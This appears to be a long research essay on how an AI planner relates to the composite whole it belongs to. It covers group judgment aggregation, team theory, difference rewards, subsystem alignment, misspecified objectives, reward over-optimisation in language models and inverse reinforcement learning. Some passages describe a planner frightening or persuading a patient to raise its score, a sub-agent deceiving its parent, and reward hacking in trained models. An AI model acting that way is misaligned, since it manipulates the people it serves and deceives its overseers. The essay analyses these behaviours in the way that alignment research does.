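Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise, and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from the two premises. If the judges vote on the conclusion, the defendant is not liable, and the court's opinions contradict each other. If they vote on the premises and derive the verdict from the results, he is liable, although two of the three judges think he isn't.

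A group can even make a decision that all its members oppose. Pettit describes three employees who own their company and are considering giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. They will do so if the danger is serious, the equipment effective and the loss of pay bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each claim, so if the company votes on each claim separately, it makes the sacrifice.

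Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. On connected questions like these, no rule that treats all members alike and all propositions alike can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements for every set of consistent members. A group can avoid the problem for a while by not agreeing on reasons, but Pettit expects it to come up eventually, because earlier decisions become premises for later ones. He argues that a group that keeps its opinions consistent, even when they go against its members' opinions, forms views and intentions of its own and deserves to count as a subject.

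That conclusion seems stronger than the voting tables can support. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test of the argument and finds no break between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. It interprets the dilemma as a lesson about how to design institutions, since people expect more consistency from a person than from a majority vote. Other philosophers object that members vote strategically. Judge 1, who thinks the defendant isn't liable, could get that verdict from a vote on the premises by denying that the defendant caused the injury, and the court's "opinion" would then reflect one judge's tactics.

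Whether or not a group has a mind of its own, a planner working for it has to consider how the group makes decisions. If a hospital committee were divided like the three employees, its members could vote unanimously for treatment B, even though voting on the reasons would lead to treatment A.

### Kulveit's missing theory and Ngo's coalitions

Kulveit compares the study of layered agents to the study of conflict before game theory, when knowledge of it was scattered across books on military strategy, gambling and board games. In *Hierarchical Agency*, he says a proper theory should be able to describe real situations, represent its objects as having intentions, and use the same type of object at every level. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a "contract" fails the last requirement, because a contract isn't an agent and so can't be a member of a larger group.

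Harsanyi's formula passes that part of the test, since a weighted sum of utility functions is itself a utility function and can go into a larger sum. But it takes the members' aims as given. Kulveit wants a theory that can also describe a whole's aims for its own members, such as a company's wish for more loyal staff. Ideally, the theory would also define what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts.

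In *Coalitional agency*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggests treating an agent's goals as smaller agents that look after their own interests and bargain with each other. One attraction of this idea is that old goals could survive as the agent becomes more intelligent. Ngo says that he respects the wishes of his younger selves, partly because he now has more resources and can satisfy those wishes with a small share of them. He hopes that AI systems will treat people similarly, though he warns against wishful thinking.

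Ngo acknowledges that it is speculative to suppose a goal inside an AI system understands its situation well enough to bargain, and that training may change the system without its goals influencing the change. It is also unclear what would stop a later version of the agent from breaking an earlier version's promises. He answers that an agent that breaks its predecessors' promises gives its successors a reason to break its own.

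In 2025 he extended the idea into a criticism of weighted sums. Members usually have to learn each other's utilities by asking, and a weighted sum rewards exaggeration, as when the patient doubles hers. Ngo would rather have members agree on procedures in which they do best by being honest. When two people share a cake, for example, one can cut it and the other choose. A more complex agent might form its beliefs through internal prediction markets, choose its plans by auction and settle its goals by voting. He described these ideas as vague and tentative.

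Some readers thought Ngo had given up weighted sums too easily. One argued that two merging AI systems will want a Pareto-optimal result, and that the merged agents that achieve this are the ones that maximise a weighted sum. Critch and Russell's theorem supports this for members who have the same beliefs and can choose a complete policy in advance. Ngo's point is about members who can lie, go back on a deal or meet situations that nobody foresaw. A patient and a planner would face all three problems, so although the theorem may correctly describe their ideal agreement, it doesn't show that they could reach it.

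Another critic denied that capable agents need subagents. A basic chess program, for example, searches for good moves using a fixed scoring rule and has no subagents to bargain with. The Portuguese man o' war is a colony of small organisms, but they are so specialised that people mistake it for a single jellyfish. The critic expected further optimisation to turn most subagents into similarly specialised "gears".

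Ngo replied that a planner needs to be nearly perfect before it can do without internal dissent. Until then, he argued, it helps to have a part that can predict that a clever plan will probably fail, even if that part can't understand the plan. He thinks coalitions and ideal maximisers would behave alike at the limit, but he places that limit well beyond superintelligence. Neither side has much evidence. The chess program shows that an agent can lack subagents, but it is still unclear whether the most capable agents will.

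### A mathematical theory of composite agents

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, define an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, where the agent favours an outcome more if it gives it a higher probability. The idea comes partly from active inference, a neuroscience theory that Kulveit explained to Filan in the interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. Someone who predicts that she will soon be holding a cup of tea can make the prediction true by picking one up. Evolution may have fixed some predictions, such as a normal body temperature, so that a cold person puts on a sweater instead of changing the prediction.

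Lee and colleagues measure the utility of an outcome to member $i$ by $\log P_i(o)$, since developers train language models to maximise the log-probability of text. They add the members' utilities with weights $\beta_i$ that sum to 1, as in Harsanyi's formula, and turn the total back into probabilities:

$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A member gains by joining, or at least doesn't lose, if

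$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log P_i] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{P_i}[\log P_i]$$

In other words, its expected utility must be at least as high when outcomes follow the whole's distribution as when they follow its own.

If there are only two outcomes and two members who differ, no choice of weights lets one gain without the other losing. With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain. Suppose there is a treatment C that the planner and the patient both like best:

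| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| Patient | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Pair, with equal weights | 3.1% | 3.1% | 93.8% |

The pair puts more probability on C than either member does alone, and each member's expected utility rises from about −0.36 to −0.32. Averaging the first two rows would give 5%, 5% and 90%, and would lower each member's expected utility to about −0.45. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never benefit one member without harming another.

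Averaging amounts to picking a member at random and letting it decide. The simulated countries didn't behave like agents under that rule either. Ngo had considered a similar voting method for settling an agent's goals, but his version lets members bargain before the draw, which might lead them to a compromise such as C.

For some sets of members, no choice of weights lets every member gain. A member can also gain while one of its own parts loses. For example, the patient might do better overall by joining the planner, even though the part of her that wants to stay in her own house does worse.

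The theory's obvious drawback is that a single number has to represent both what an agent expects and what it wants. The theory doesn't fit a patient who is almost certain that she will end up in a nursing home and dreads it. Kulveit mentions the related problem that an active inference system without some extra source of preferences would mostly try to make its surroundings predictable.

### Which agent is it part of?

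Lee and colleagues also prove that any agent in their theory can be split into any number of different subagents. To split an agent with distribution $P$ into two subagents with equal weights, one can give the first almost any distribution $P_1$ and the second a distribution proportional to $P^2/P_1$. Combining the two gives $P$ again.

Suppose an agent made of other agents chooses A and B with equal probability. It could have two members, one who favours A by 80 to 20 and another who favours B by 80 to 20. Their preferences could also be 99 to 1 in opposite directions, or there could be ten members with ten different opinions. The group would behave identically in each case, so nobody could work out its members' values from its behaviour.

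The same mathematics counts too many agents as parts of others. Lee and colleagues' results guarantee that, for any other agent that gives every outcome some probability, one can invent two further members that combine with the planner to form exactly that agent. By this standard, the planner is part of its patient, but also part of a stranger or an enemy. Lee and colleagues seem right not to claim that these parts correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained model, because a mathematical decomposition doesn't show that the parts exist or have anything to do with each other.

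We have to look at causes to determine what the planner is part of. If changing the planner's aims would change what the patient does, and changing the patient's aims would change what the planner recommends, then the two are connected in a way that the planner and the stranger are not. Jørgensen and colleagues' test uses this kind of evidence, since it requires the model of the whole to correctly predict the effects of intervening on the members.

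Causal evidence rules out the invented wholes but can leave several real ones. The planner may belong to the pair it forms with the patient, to the hospital that runs it and to a company that operates thousands of copies, and each of these might pass the test for agency. Suppose the pair gives years of life a weight of 0.2 and the hospital gives them 0.6. Treatment B is then better for the pair (7.2 to 5.6), while treatment A is better for the hospital (8.8 to 7.6). An instruction to do what is best for "the agent it is part of" therefore wouldn't determine which treatment the planner should choose.

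## How do the values of the whole determine the best action for a part?

Suppose the patient and her planner form a single whole, and everyone accepts a utility function for it, including the weights. To choose the action that gives the pair the highest utility, the planner has to list its own options and predict what the patient will do, because it controls only some of what happens to the pair.

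### Team theory

Suppose a drug comes as tablets, which work only if the patient has breakfast at home, or as injections, which work only at a clinic. Each evening the planner orders one form for the next morning, and the patient decides where to spend the morning. Neither knows what the other has chosen. The pair's utility is:

| | Patient stays at home | Patient goes to the clinic |
|---|---|---|
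| Planner orders tablets | 2 | 0 |
| Planner orders injections | 0 | 3 |

The best plan for the pair is injections at the clinic. But if the patient will stay at home, the planner should order tablets, because they would have a utility of 2 and injections would have a utility of 0. If the planner thinks she will stay at home with probability $p$, tablets have an expected utility of $2p$ and injections $3(1-p)$, so it should order tablets whenever $p$ is above 3/5. The planner's best order therefore depends on its forecast of what the patient will do, even when the pair's values stay the same.

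Team theory is the study of problems like this, in which several people choose separately but share one goal. The economist Jacob Marschak introduced it in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) as a particularly simple case of organisation, and Radner and Marschak developed it in *Team Decision Problems* (1955). *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos, 2025) describes a team by its members, the strategies available to them, what each member knows, their shared objective and whether they can communicate.

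A plan is *team-optimal* if no other plan does better, and *person-by-person optimal* if no member could improve it by changing only their own action. Every team-optimal plan is also person-by-person optimal, but the reverse isn't true. The tablets-at-home plan is person-by-person optimal because if either the patient or the planner switched alone, the pair's utility would fall to zero.

A superintelligent planner would know that injections are better. It should order injections if it can tell the patient and she will go to the clinic, but tablets if she is afraid of needles and will stay at home whatever it says. A planner that always did its part of the ideal plan would do worse than a much less intelligent one that knew her habits.

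Some teams can't get stuck in this way. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) gives a theorem of Radner's for teams whose costs are convex and smooth. Roughly, if the team's utility is a smooth hill with one peak, and no member can gain by a small change, then the team is at the peak (given some technical conditions). This can fail if the utility isn't smooth. Suppose the patient exercises for $x$ hours, the planner books $y$ hours of physiotherapy, and the pair's utility is the smaller of the two minus 0.1 for every hour either of them adds. With one hour each, the utility is 0.8. An extra hour from either alone lowers it to 0.7, but an extra hour from both raises it to 1.6. The utility has no false peaks, but it has a sharp ridge where $x = y$, and members who move one at a time can't climb along it.

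The best plan also depends on what the members know. Suppose the clinic is closed on half of all days, and the planner knows which days but can't tell the patient. If the patient always stays at home and the planner always orders tablets, the pair gets 2 a day. If she always goes to the clinic, the pair gets 3 on the half of days when it is open, or 1.5 a day on average. The planner should therefore order tablets every day, even when it knows the clinic is open. If it could message her each evening, the pair would get 3 on open days and 2 on closed days. That averages 2.5 a day, 0.5 more than without the messages.

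Evstigneev, Vanaei and Zhitlukhin (2025), in *Team Problems and Stochastic Programming*, treat a member's ignorance as a constraint on the team, like a limited budget. For a class of problems with concave objectives, they prove that these constraints have "shadow prices", which measure how much the team would gain if a constraint were slightly looser. A superintelligent part could know far more than the other parts, but much of its knowledge would be worth nothing to the whole if they couldn't respond to it.

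Finding the best plan can also be hard. According to *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, Radner solved a special case in which linear rules are optimal, but John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans proved that the general problem is NP-hard. No known method solves every large case of an NP-hard problem quickly, so even a superintelligence might have to settle for a plan that is good but not the best.

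### When is it safe for a part to pursue its own objective?

Team theory assumes that every member wants what the team wants. The economist Theodore Groves pointed out that employees far down the hierarchy of a large organisation may have quite different objectives, especially if its leaders can't monitor them.

Even when the whole's utility is just the sum of its members' utilities, the sum can suffer if each member looks after only its own term. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) illustrates this with an example about roads. Two routes connect two towns. Each has a narrow stretch, where the travel time is 10 times the number of people on it, and a wide stretch, where the travel time is 50 plus the number of people on it. Six travellers split evenly between the routes, so each trip takes 30 + 53 = 83 units of time.

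Someone then builds a shortcut that joins the two narrow stretches and costs 10 plus the number of people on it. The first traveller to use it pays 30 + 11 + 40 = 81, which saves her 2. But the three other people on her second narrow stretch now pay 10 more each, while the two still on the wide stretch she left save 1 each, so the total cost rises from 498 to 524. Others have the same reason to switch, and once nobody can gain by changing route, all six pay 92, compared with 83 before the shortcut.

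Wolpert and Tumer therefore propose a stricter condition. A component's objective is *factored* if, whatever the other components do, it ranks the component's actions in the same order as the whole's utility does.

A planner that values only years of life may or may not meet this condition, depending on its options. Its objective can be harmless at first and become harmful when the planner is clever enough to find a new option. With equal weights on years of life and independent years, the pair agrees with the planner that treatment A is the better of the two available, and gets a score of 8 from it. Suppose the planner then invents a treatment that gives 13 years of life but only one independent year. It would choose the new treatment, because it expects only 12 years of life from A, and the pair's score would fall to 7.

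One way to construct an objective that is always factored is to use the *difference reward*:

$$D_i(a_i, a_{-i}) = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i})$$

Here $G$ is the whole's utility, $a_i$ is the component's action, $a_{-i}$ is what all the other parts do, and $c_i$ is a fixed default action, such as doing nothing. The component's score is the whole's utility minus what that utility would have been with the default. If the component switches from $a_i$ to $a_i'$, the default term is the same before and after, so it cancels:

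$$D_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - D_i(a_i, a_{-i}) = G(a_i', a_{-i}) - G(a_i, a_{-i})$$

The component's score therefore changes by exactly as much as the whole's utility, whichever default the designer picks. Wolpert and Tumer call this score the "wonderful life utility", after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what the world would have been like if he had never existed.

In the road example, the traveller's default could be staying at home, which would make the total for the other five 393. Her score is 393 minus the group's actual total. That total is 498 if she keeps to her original route and 524 if she takes the shortcut, so her score is −105 or −131. Switching would lower her score by 26, the same amount it would add to the group's total, so she keeps to her original route. Wolpert and Tumer tested a version of this on simulated computer networks, where programs at each junction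 decided which way to send data. Costs were up to 32% higher when the programs instead chose the route with the lowest cost for the data they were sending.

Giving every component the whole's utility as its score would also be factored, and simpler. But a component in a large system can hardly tell what effect it had on that score. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari compared this approach with difference rewards in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*. In their packing problem, 20 learning programs each chose a bin for one item, and the aim was to use as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, the programs used 3.3 bins on average with difference rewards and 7.8 with the whole's score. A superintelligent component would presumably be much better at working out its own effect, so it would have less need of difference rewards.

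Difference rewards don't solve the tablet problem. If the default is to order nothing, a planner whose patient stays at home scores 2 for tablets and 0 for injections, so it keeps ordering tablets. A factored objective ensures only that each part does the best it can given what the others do.

The problem is more serious when a component can influence the other parts, because the default term cancels only if it doesn't depend on what the component did. Suppose the planner can either encourage the patient to exercise or frighten her into giving it up and relying on its treatments. The planner's designers calculate the default term by removing the treatments but keeping her exercise at the level that resulted from the planner's influence.

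| | Pair's utility | Without the treatments | Planner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner encourages her | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Planner frightens her | 8 | 1 | 7 |

The planner gains by frightening her, because this makes her worse off without the planner. To prevent this, Wolpert and Tumer fix the value of everything the component's action affects, as well as the action itself. If the default also removes the exercise, the pair's utility without the planner is 1 in both cases. The planner then scores 9 for encouraging her and 7 for frightening her.

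Identifying everything an action affects is hard, and Wolpert and Tumer use an estimate in their experiments. A superintelligent planner's actions might affect nearly everything the patient does. If the designers held all of that fixed, the default term would be nearly constant, and the difference reward would be roughly the pair's own utility minus a constant. The more a component can influence the rest of the whole, the fewer safe objectives it can have that leave out most of what the whole cares about.

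### When a different goal works better

It may seem to follow that a component should always have an objective that agrees with the whole's. For a component of limited ability, this is often false. In 2010 Singh, Lewis and colleagues published *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, which separates the score a designer cares about from the reward the agent tries to maximise. They define the *optimal reward* as the one that leads the agent to do best by the designer's score:

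$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in R}\; \mathbb{E}\big[F(h) \mid \text{the agent pursues } r\big]$$

Here $R$ is a set of possible rewards, $h$ is everything that happens in the agent's lifetime, and $F$ is the designer's score. Since $R$ includes the designer's score expressed as a reward, the best reward in $R$ does at least as well as that one. Singh and colleagues asked whether it could do better.

In one experiment, a simulated bird lived on a grid of nine squares, arranged as three dead-end corridors. There was always one worm, at the end of a corridor. When the bird ate it, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor. The bird couldn't see a worm until it was on the same square, and it planned as if what it currently saw was all there was to know. The designer's score was the number of worms the bird ate in 10,000 steps, averaged over 200 runs.

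| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's own | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

"Novelty" means doing something in a square that the bird hadn't done there recently. A bird that cared only about worms usually got stuck, because it expected to find food where it had found food before. A bird that cared mostly about novelty kept moving through the corridors, so it kept finding worms.

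In the other experiment, an agent had to find two boxes, open them and eat the food inside before the food escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first half of the agent's life. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, and the best one made opening a box more attractive than most other things a hungry agent could do. The agent therefore learned to open the boxes while they were still empty, and could use that skill when the food arrived. Some other reward functions made it open boxes even more often, but then it didn't take the time to eat.

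Giving an agent a reward different from the designer's helps by making up for the agent's mistakes. An agent that could always find the best policy for its reward would gain nothing from a substitute, because the designer's own reward would already lead it to the policy that the designer's score ranks highest. Similarly, Singh and colleagues accept that an agent with enough time, a stable environment and an adequate learning method would eventually do as well as possible with the designer's reward. They quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that evolution would do best to make creatures want only descendants if those creatures fully understood the world, but that creatures without that understanding do better if they also want food and sex.

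Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested how the advantage changes with planning ability. They let the bird see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. A bird that couldn't plan at all moved at random whatever its reward. A bird that could plan eight or more steps ahead could find a path to the worm from anywhere on the grid, and the designer's own reward was as good as any other. Between these two levels, the substitute reward helped, sometimes as much as planning two steps further would have.

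A bird that kept track of where a worm might be ate about 0.115 worms per step, while the bird that couldn't see worms ate 0.075 with the best substitute reward. The substitute reward therefore made up for much of the limitation, but not all of it.

The same pattern should hold for planners. Suppose a simple planner advising a patient looks only a month ahead, and the benefits of a daily walk take a year to appear. Its designers might be right to reward it for every walk she takes, even if she doesn't care about walking. A planner that could look ten years ahead would recommend the walks without that reward. If it were still rewarded for every walk, it might send her out on a day when she needed rest.

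This suggests that designers should give a more capable component an objective closer to the whole's. How close depends on the problem as well as the component. Planning eight steps ahead is enough on a grid of nine squares, but no system could plan a human life so completely. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* notes that all learning agents in practice have limited computing, memory or data. A superintelligence would have limits too, so a substitute goal might still help it with some tasks.

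Finding the right substitute would be a separate problem. Singh and colleagues could try thousands of rewards because a bad one only left a simulated bird hungry. Later methods, such as the one in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), improve the reward while the agent is running. This is more efficient, but it still means learning from what the agent does with an imperfect reward. That seems much less acceptable for a system that could do serious harm before anyone corrected it than for a simulated bird.

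### Subsystem alignment

A capable agent may also create its own components. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the term *subsystem alignment* for the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against it or each other. In one example, an agent that wants to save the world needs money, so it creates a sub-agent that wants only to make money. The sub-agent might then propose plans that look like ordinary business but would destroy the world to make more money.

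One reason an agent might create a part with a different goal is that dividing a task may be the only efficient way to do it. For example, an agent that builds houses might give the stairs to a subsystem. The subsystem should value stairs only as part of a house, so it should stop if the owner decides on a bungalow. In principle, the agent could give the subsystem a difference reward, equal to the value of the house with the stairs minus its value without them. But the subsystem would then have to predict how good the whole house will be, which would in effect make it a second house-builder and defeat the purpose of dividing the task.

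The builder could instead judge the stairs itself and give the subsystem a score. The subsystem then wouldn't need to understand houses, but it would have a reason to make the builder think the stairs are good even if they aren't. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this danger with an agent that has one part for forming accurate beliefs and another for acting on them. If the acting part judges its success by those beliefs, and becomes much more capable than the other part, it may find deceiving the other part easier than succeeding. They admit that this design is a caricature, since real systems don't usually divide so neatly.

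An agent can also create such a part by accident. When it doesn't know how to solve a problem, it may search through many possible programs and keep one that works. Training an AI system is a search of this kind. If the search is powerful enough, the program it finds may itself choose actions to achieve a goal, and that goal may match the agent's only in the cases the agent checked. To avoid this, Demski and Garrabrant consider searching only for designs of stairs, never for something that cares about stairs. This seems sensible when the agent knows what a design looks like, but it is harder when the agent needs a program that can solve problems nobody has solved, because programs that pursue goals may be among the best at that.

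They don't claim to know how likely this is. Their main example is evolution, which selected for organisms that reproduce and produced people, who want many other things. Their advice, which doesn't depend on the exact probability, is that an agent with intelligent parts shouldn't rely on being able to outsmart them, and that its design shouldn't assume the parts will remain about equally capable.

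A patient's superintelligent planner could hold a very detailed account of what she wants, unlike the stairs subsystem, which has to be simpler than the house-builder and so cannot hold the builder's full goal. But the patient is much less able than the builder to judge the work. If the planner's score came from her monthly reports on how she felt, it could raise the score by persuading her that she was well, and she would have little chance of noticing.

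## Can a person's values be specified precisely enough for a superintelligence to act on?

A planner scored on the patient's monthly reports can raise its score by influencing them. The patient might avoid this by giving the planner her values directly. *Value specification* means stating or learning what someone values in a form a system can act on. A written list of the patient's values usually leaves something out. The planner could instead infer her values from what she does, but her behavior is compatible with many different sets of values.

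### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who gives a powerful system an incomplete list of what she values. They assume that:

- she values several goods, and more of any of them is better for her
- the system's objective mentions only some of these goods, and more of any of those raises its score
- resources are limited and every good uses some, so eventually more of one means less of another
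- each good has a lowest possible level
- the system keeps going until its score is as high as it can get

If this process settles, every good missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible level. This is because the system gains by taking resources from anything its objective leaves out, like the agent that strips a region it doesn't care about.

Suppose the patient has 100 free hours a month to divide between treatment ($x$) and her family ($y$). Her utility is $\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y}$, so each extra hour of either adds less than the hour before. The planner's objective is only $\sqrt{x}$, which leaves out time with her family.

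| Hours of treatment | Hours with family | Planner's score | Patient's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 (start) | 64 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 64 | 36 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 96 | 4 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The planner helps her slightly at first and then does much more harm than good. If she started out using all her hours, with some spent on each, she always ends up worse off than she began.

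The loss in this example is limited because she can't spend fewer than zero hours with her family. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted good can fall far enough and, roughly, if a world pushed too far in any direction is either impossible or bad for her. Diminishing returns help to meet this second condition. A guaranteed minimum of the omitted good limits the loss. If nobody could reduce her family time below 36 hours, the planner would stop at a utility of 14, where she started.

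Even with the assumption about resources, the model allows for the possibility that treatment gives her more energy for her family, so that she gets more of both for years. But a planner that optimizes only for treatment will keep pursuing it when the two begin to compete.

One remedy is to forbid the system from changing anything its objective doesn't mention. Any increase in its score is then a real gain for the person, if the objective scores the listed goods the way she values them. But it is hard to make a system leave so many things unchanged when nobody has listed them.

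Another remedy is to keep changing the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of a good as roughly how much utility the person gains per unit of resource spent on it. At the start of the example, the sensitivity is about 0.083 for an hour of treatment and 0.063 for an hour with family, so an objective that includes only treatment does no harm yet. The sensitivities are equal at 50 hours each, which is when she should change the objective or stop the planner. This works only if the system doesn't waste resources, doesn't interfere with her changes and moves slowly enough for her to react. A superintelligence might move from the second row of the table to the last before she noticed anything.

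An objective can also go wrong by rewarding a means as if it were an end. Suppose a visit to her sister abroad is worth 100 points to the patient, and she needs to save for 50 months to afford each one. Savings are worth nothing to her in themselves, but the designers give the planner 5 points for every month in which she has enough money for the trip. Visits average 2 points a month and keeping the money earns 5, so the planner keeps the money and she never goes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves a result of this kind, in which even a small reward for the means leads to severe misalignment.

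### Over-optimisation in language models

Developers often train a language model to get high scores from another model, a cheap substitute for human judgement. To check whether the answers improve, researchers compare these scores with a "gold" score that the language model is not trained to raise. In 2023 Leo Gao and colleagues found that the gold score typically rises at first and then stalls or falls.

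Recent experiments show the same pattern. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions, using a cheap judge to mark its answers against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one that cost about 20 times as much graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%. The stronger judge makes mistakes too, but a constant bias couldn't make its scores rise and then fall. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak, and ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step reduced that fall to between 16 and 18 points.

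A legal model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) was 43 percentage points less accurate on 320 test examples after training. It got 141 examples wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 changed from wrong to right. Meanwhile, its answers became longer and included more citations and legal jargon.

A score can be imperfect without leading to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score which is always too high by the same amount still ranks every answer correctly. Errors cause harm when they favour particular kinds of answer, because training then produces more of those answers.

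More data about people's preferences helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons, each a choice of the better of two answers, and $K$ measures how far optimisation moves the model from its original behaviour. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further optimisation brings no improvement and may do harm. By this formula, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the range tested, raises the achievable improvement by only about 40%. A large model supplied the preferences, so the result still needs testing with people. Updating the objective by repeatedly retraining on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

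It may at least be possible to predict when a score is safe to use. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) use a small set of human ratings to estimate how much people will gain from mild optimisation. They checked their forecasts up to a shift of 0.10 on the scale that measures $K$. By the usual formula, just picking the higher-scoring of two answers is a shift of about 0.19. They make no claims about strong optimisation, and a superintelligence would presumably optimise much harder than in their tests. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies the extreme case. As Aouad and colleagues describe its model, an agent that optimises such an objective over a large enough range of outcomes will probably cause a catastrophe.

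### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

If the patient can't list everything she values, perhaps the planner could learn her values by watching her. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers from behaviour a reward function that would make that behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero for everything, because every behaviour is optimal under that reward.

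Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward changes no decision. But suppose the patient takes the red bus to the seaside every Saturday rather than the blue bus to the shops. A reward of 1 for being at the seaside would explain her choice, and so would a reward of 1 for riding the red bus. If the bus company swaps the routes, she should take the blue bus to the seaside under the first reward, but the red bus to the shops under the second.

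This is a case of a general rule, which Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace through both economics and machine learning. If a reward function $r$ explains someone's behaviour, so does

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

Here $s$ is her present situation, $a$ is her action, $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that situation $s'$ comes next, and $\beta$ is the weight she gives to the next period. The function $h$ can be anything. In effect, the formula adds $h$ to her reward for each situation she is about to enter and subtracts it once she is there, so it doesn't affect which course of action is best. Setting $h$ to 1 for the seaside and 0 for everywhere else (with $\beta = 1$) moves her reward from the seaside to the bus ride.

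The planner could resolve this by waiting until the routes changed and seeing which bus she took. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments can determine its rewards up to a constant. The method is also useful when it can't identify rewards exactly. Google Maps used it to learn route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. The task is easier because people who ask for directions mostly want similar things, such as a short journey and little traffic.

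### Beliefs and values can trade places

The planner usually doesn't know what the patient believes either. If she can be in ten situations and has two actions in each, then by Rawat and Rust's count it takes 211 numbers to fully describe her rewards, beliefs and patience, but her behaviour provides only 10 numbers.

Suppose she judges treatments by years of life and thinks A has an even chance of going well. Now double the weight she puts on A going well, rescale so that the probabilities still add up to 1, and halve all her utilities in that case:

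| | Probability | Utility of choosing A | Utility of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | | | |
| A would go well | 1/2 | 20 | 8 |
| A would go badly | 1/2 | 4 | 8 |
| *Expected utility* | | *12* | *8* |
| **Changed** | | | |
| A would go well | 2/3 | 10 | 4 |
| A would go badly | 1/3 | 4 | 8 |
| *Expected utility* | | *8* | *5.33* |

Both totals are two-thirds of what they were, so A still wins. The same holds for any other option, because each state's probability and utility enter the calculation only as a product. If $k(w)$ is the factor that multiplies the weight on state $w$, then

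$$P'(w) = \frac{k(w)P(w)}{Z},\qquad U'(a,w) = \frac{U(a,w)}{k(w)},\qquad EU'(a) = \frac{EU(a)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. (Her choice mustn't affect which state she is in, as it doesn't here.) No choice she makes could therefore show which description is correct.

This matters because a superintelligent planner is supposed to keep her values and replace her beliefs with better ones. If the same change is made a second time, she gives A an 80% chance of going well, with utilities in that case of 5 for A and 2 for B. She still chooses A, by an expected utility of 4.8 to 3.2. But if the planner corrects her 80% to the true 50% and keeps these utilities, B wins by 5 to 4.5. Under the original description, her forecast was already right, so the planner should choose A.

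*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) reaches a related conclusion, that behaviour only partly reveals an agent's model of the world. An observer who knows either the agent's beliefs or its values can often work out the other. Rawat and Rust describe a study that recovered professional tennis players' beliefs about their serves by assuming that they wanted to win. Economists often infer values instead, by assuming that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. That is a poor assumption about a patient whose reason for having a planner is that it forecasts better than she does. It seems more reasonable to assume that a year of life is worth the same to her whether or not A would have gone well, which rules out the changed descriptions. The planner could also ask her how likely she thinks A is to work.

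### Telling goals from mistakes

So far the patient has chosen well by her own standards, but real people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of a reward function $R$ and a decision procedure $p$, which includes all of a person's biases:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

They suppose that an observer already knows the person's whole policy $\pi$, and ask whether this reveals $R$. It doesn't, because for any reward function at all there is some decision procedure that turns it into $\pi$. Suppose the patient always refuses to enter a nursing home:

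| What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| To stay out of nursing homes | Fairly sensibly, with ordinary human mistakes |
| Nothing | She would act this way whatever she wanted |
| To perform exactly the actions she performs | She always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To live in a nursing home | She systematically acts against her own wishes |

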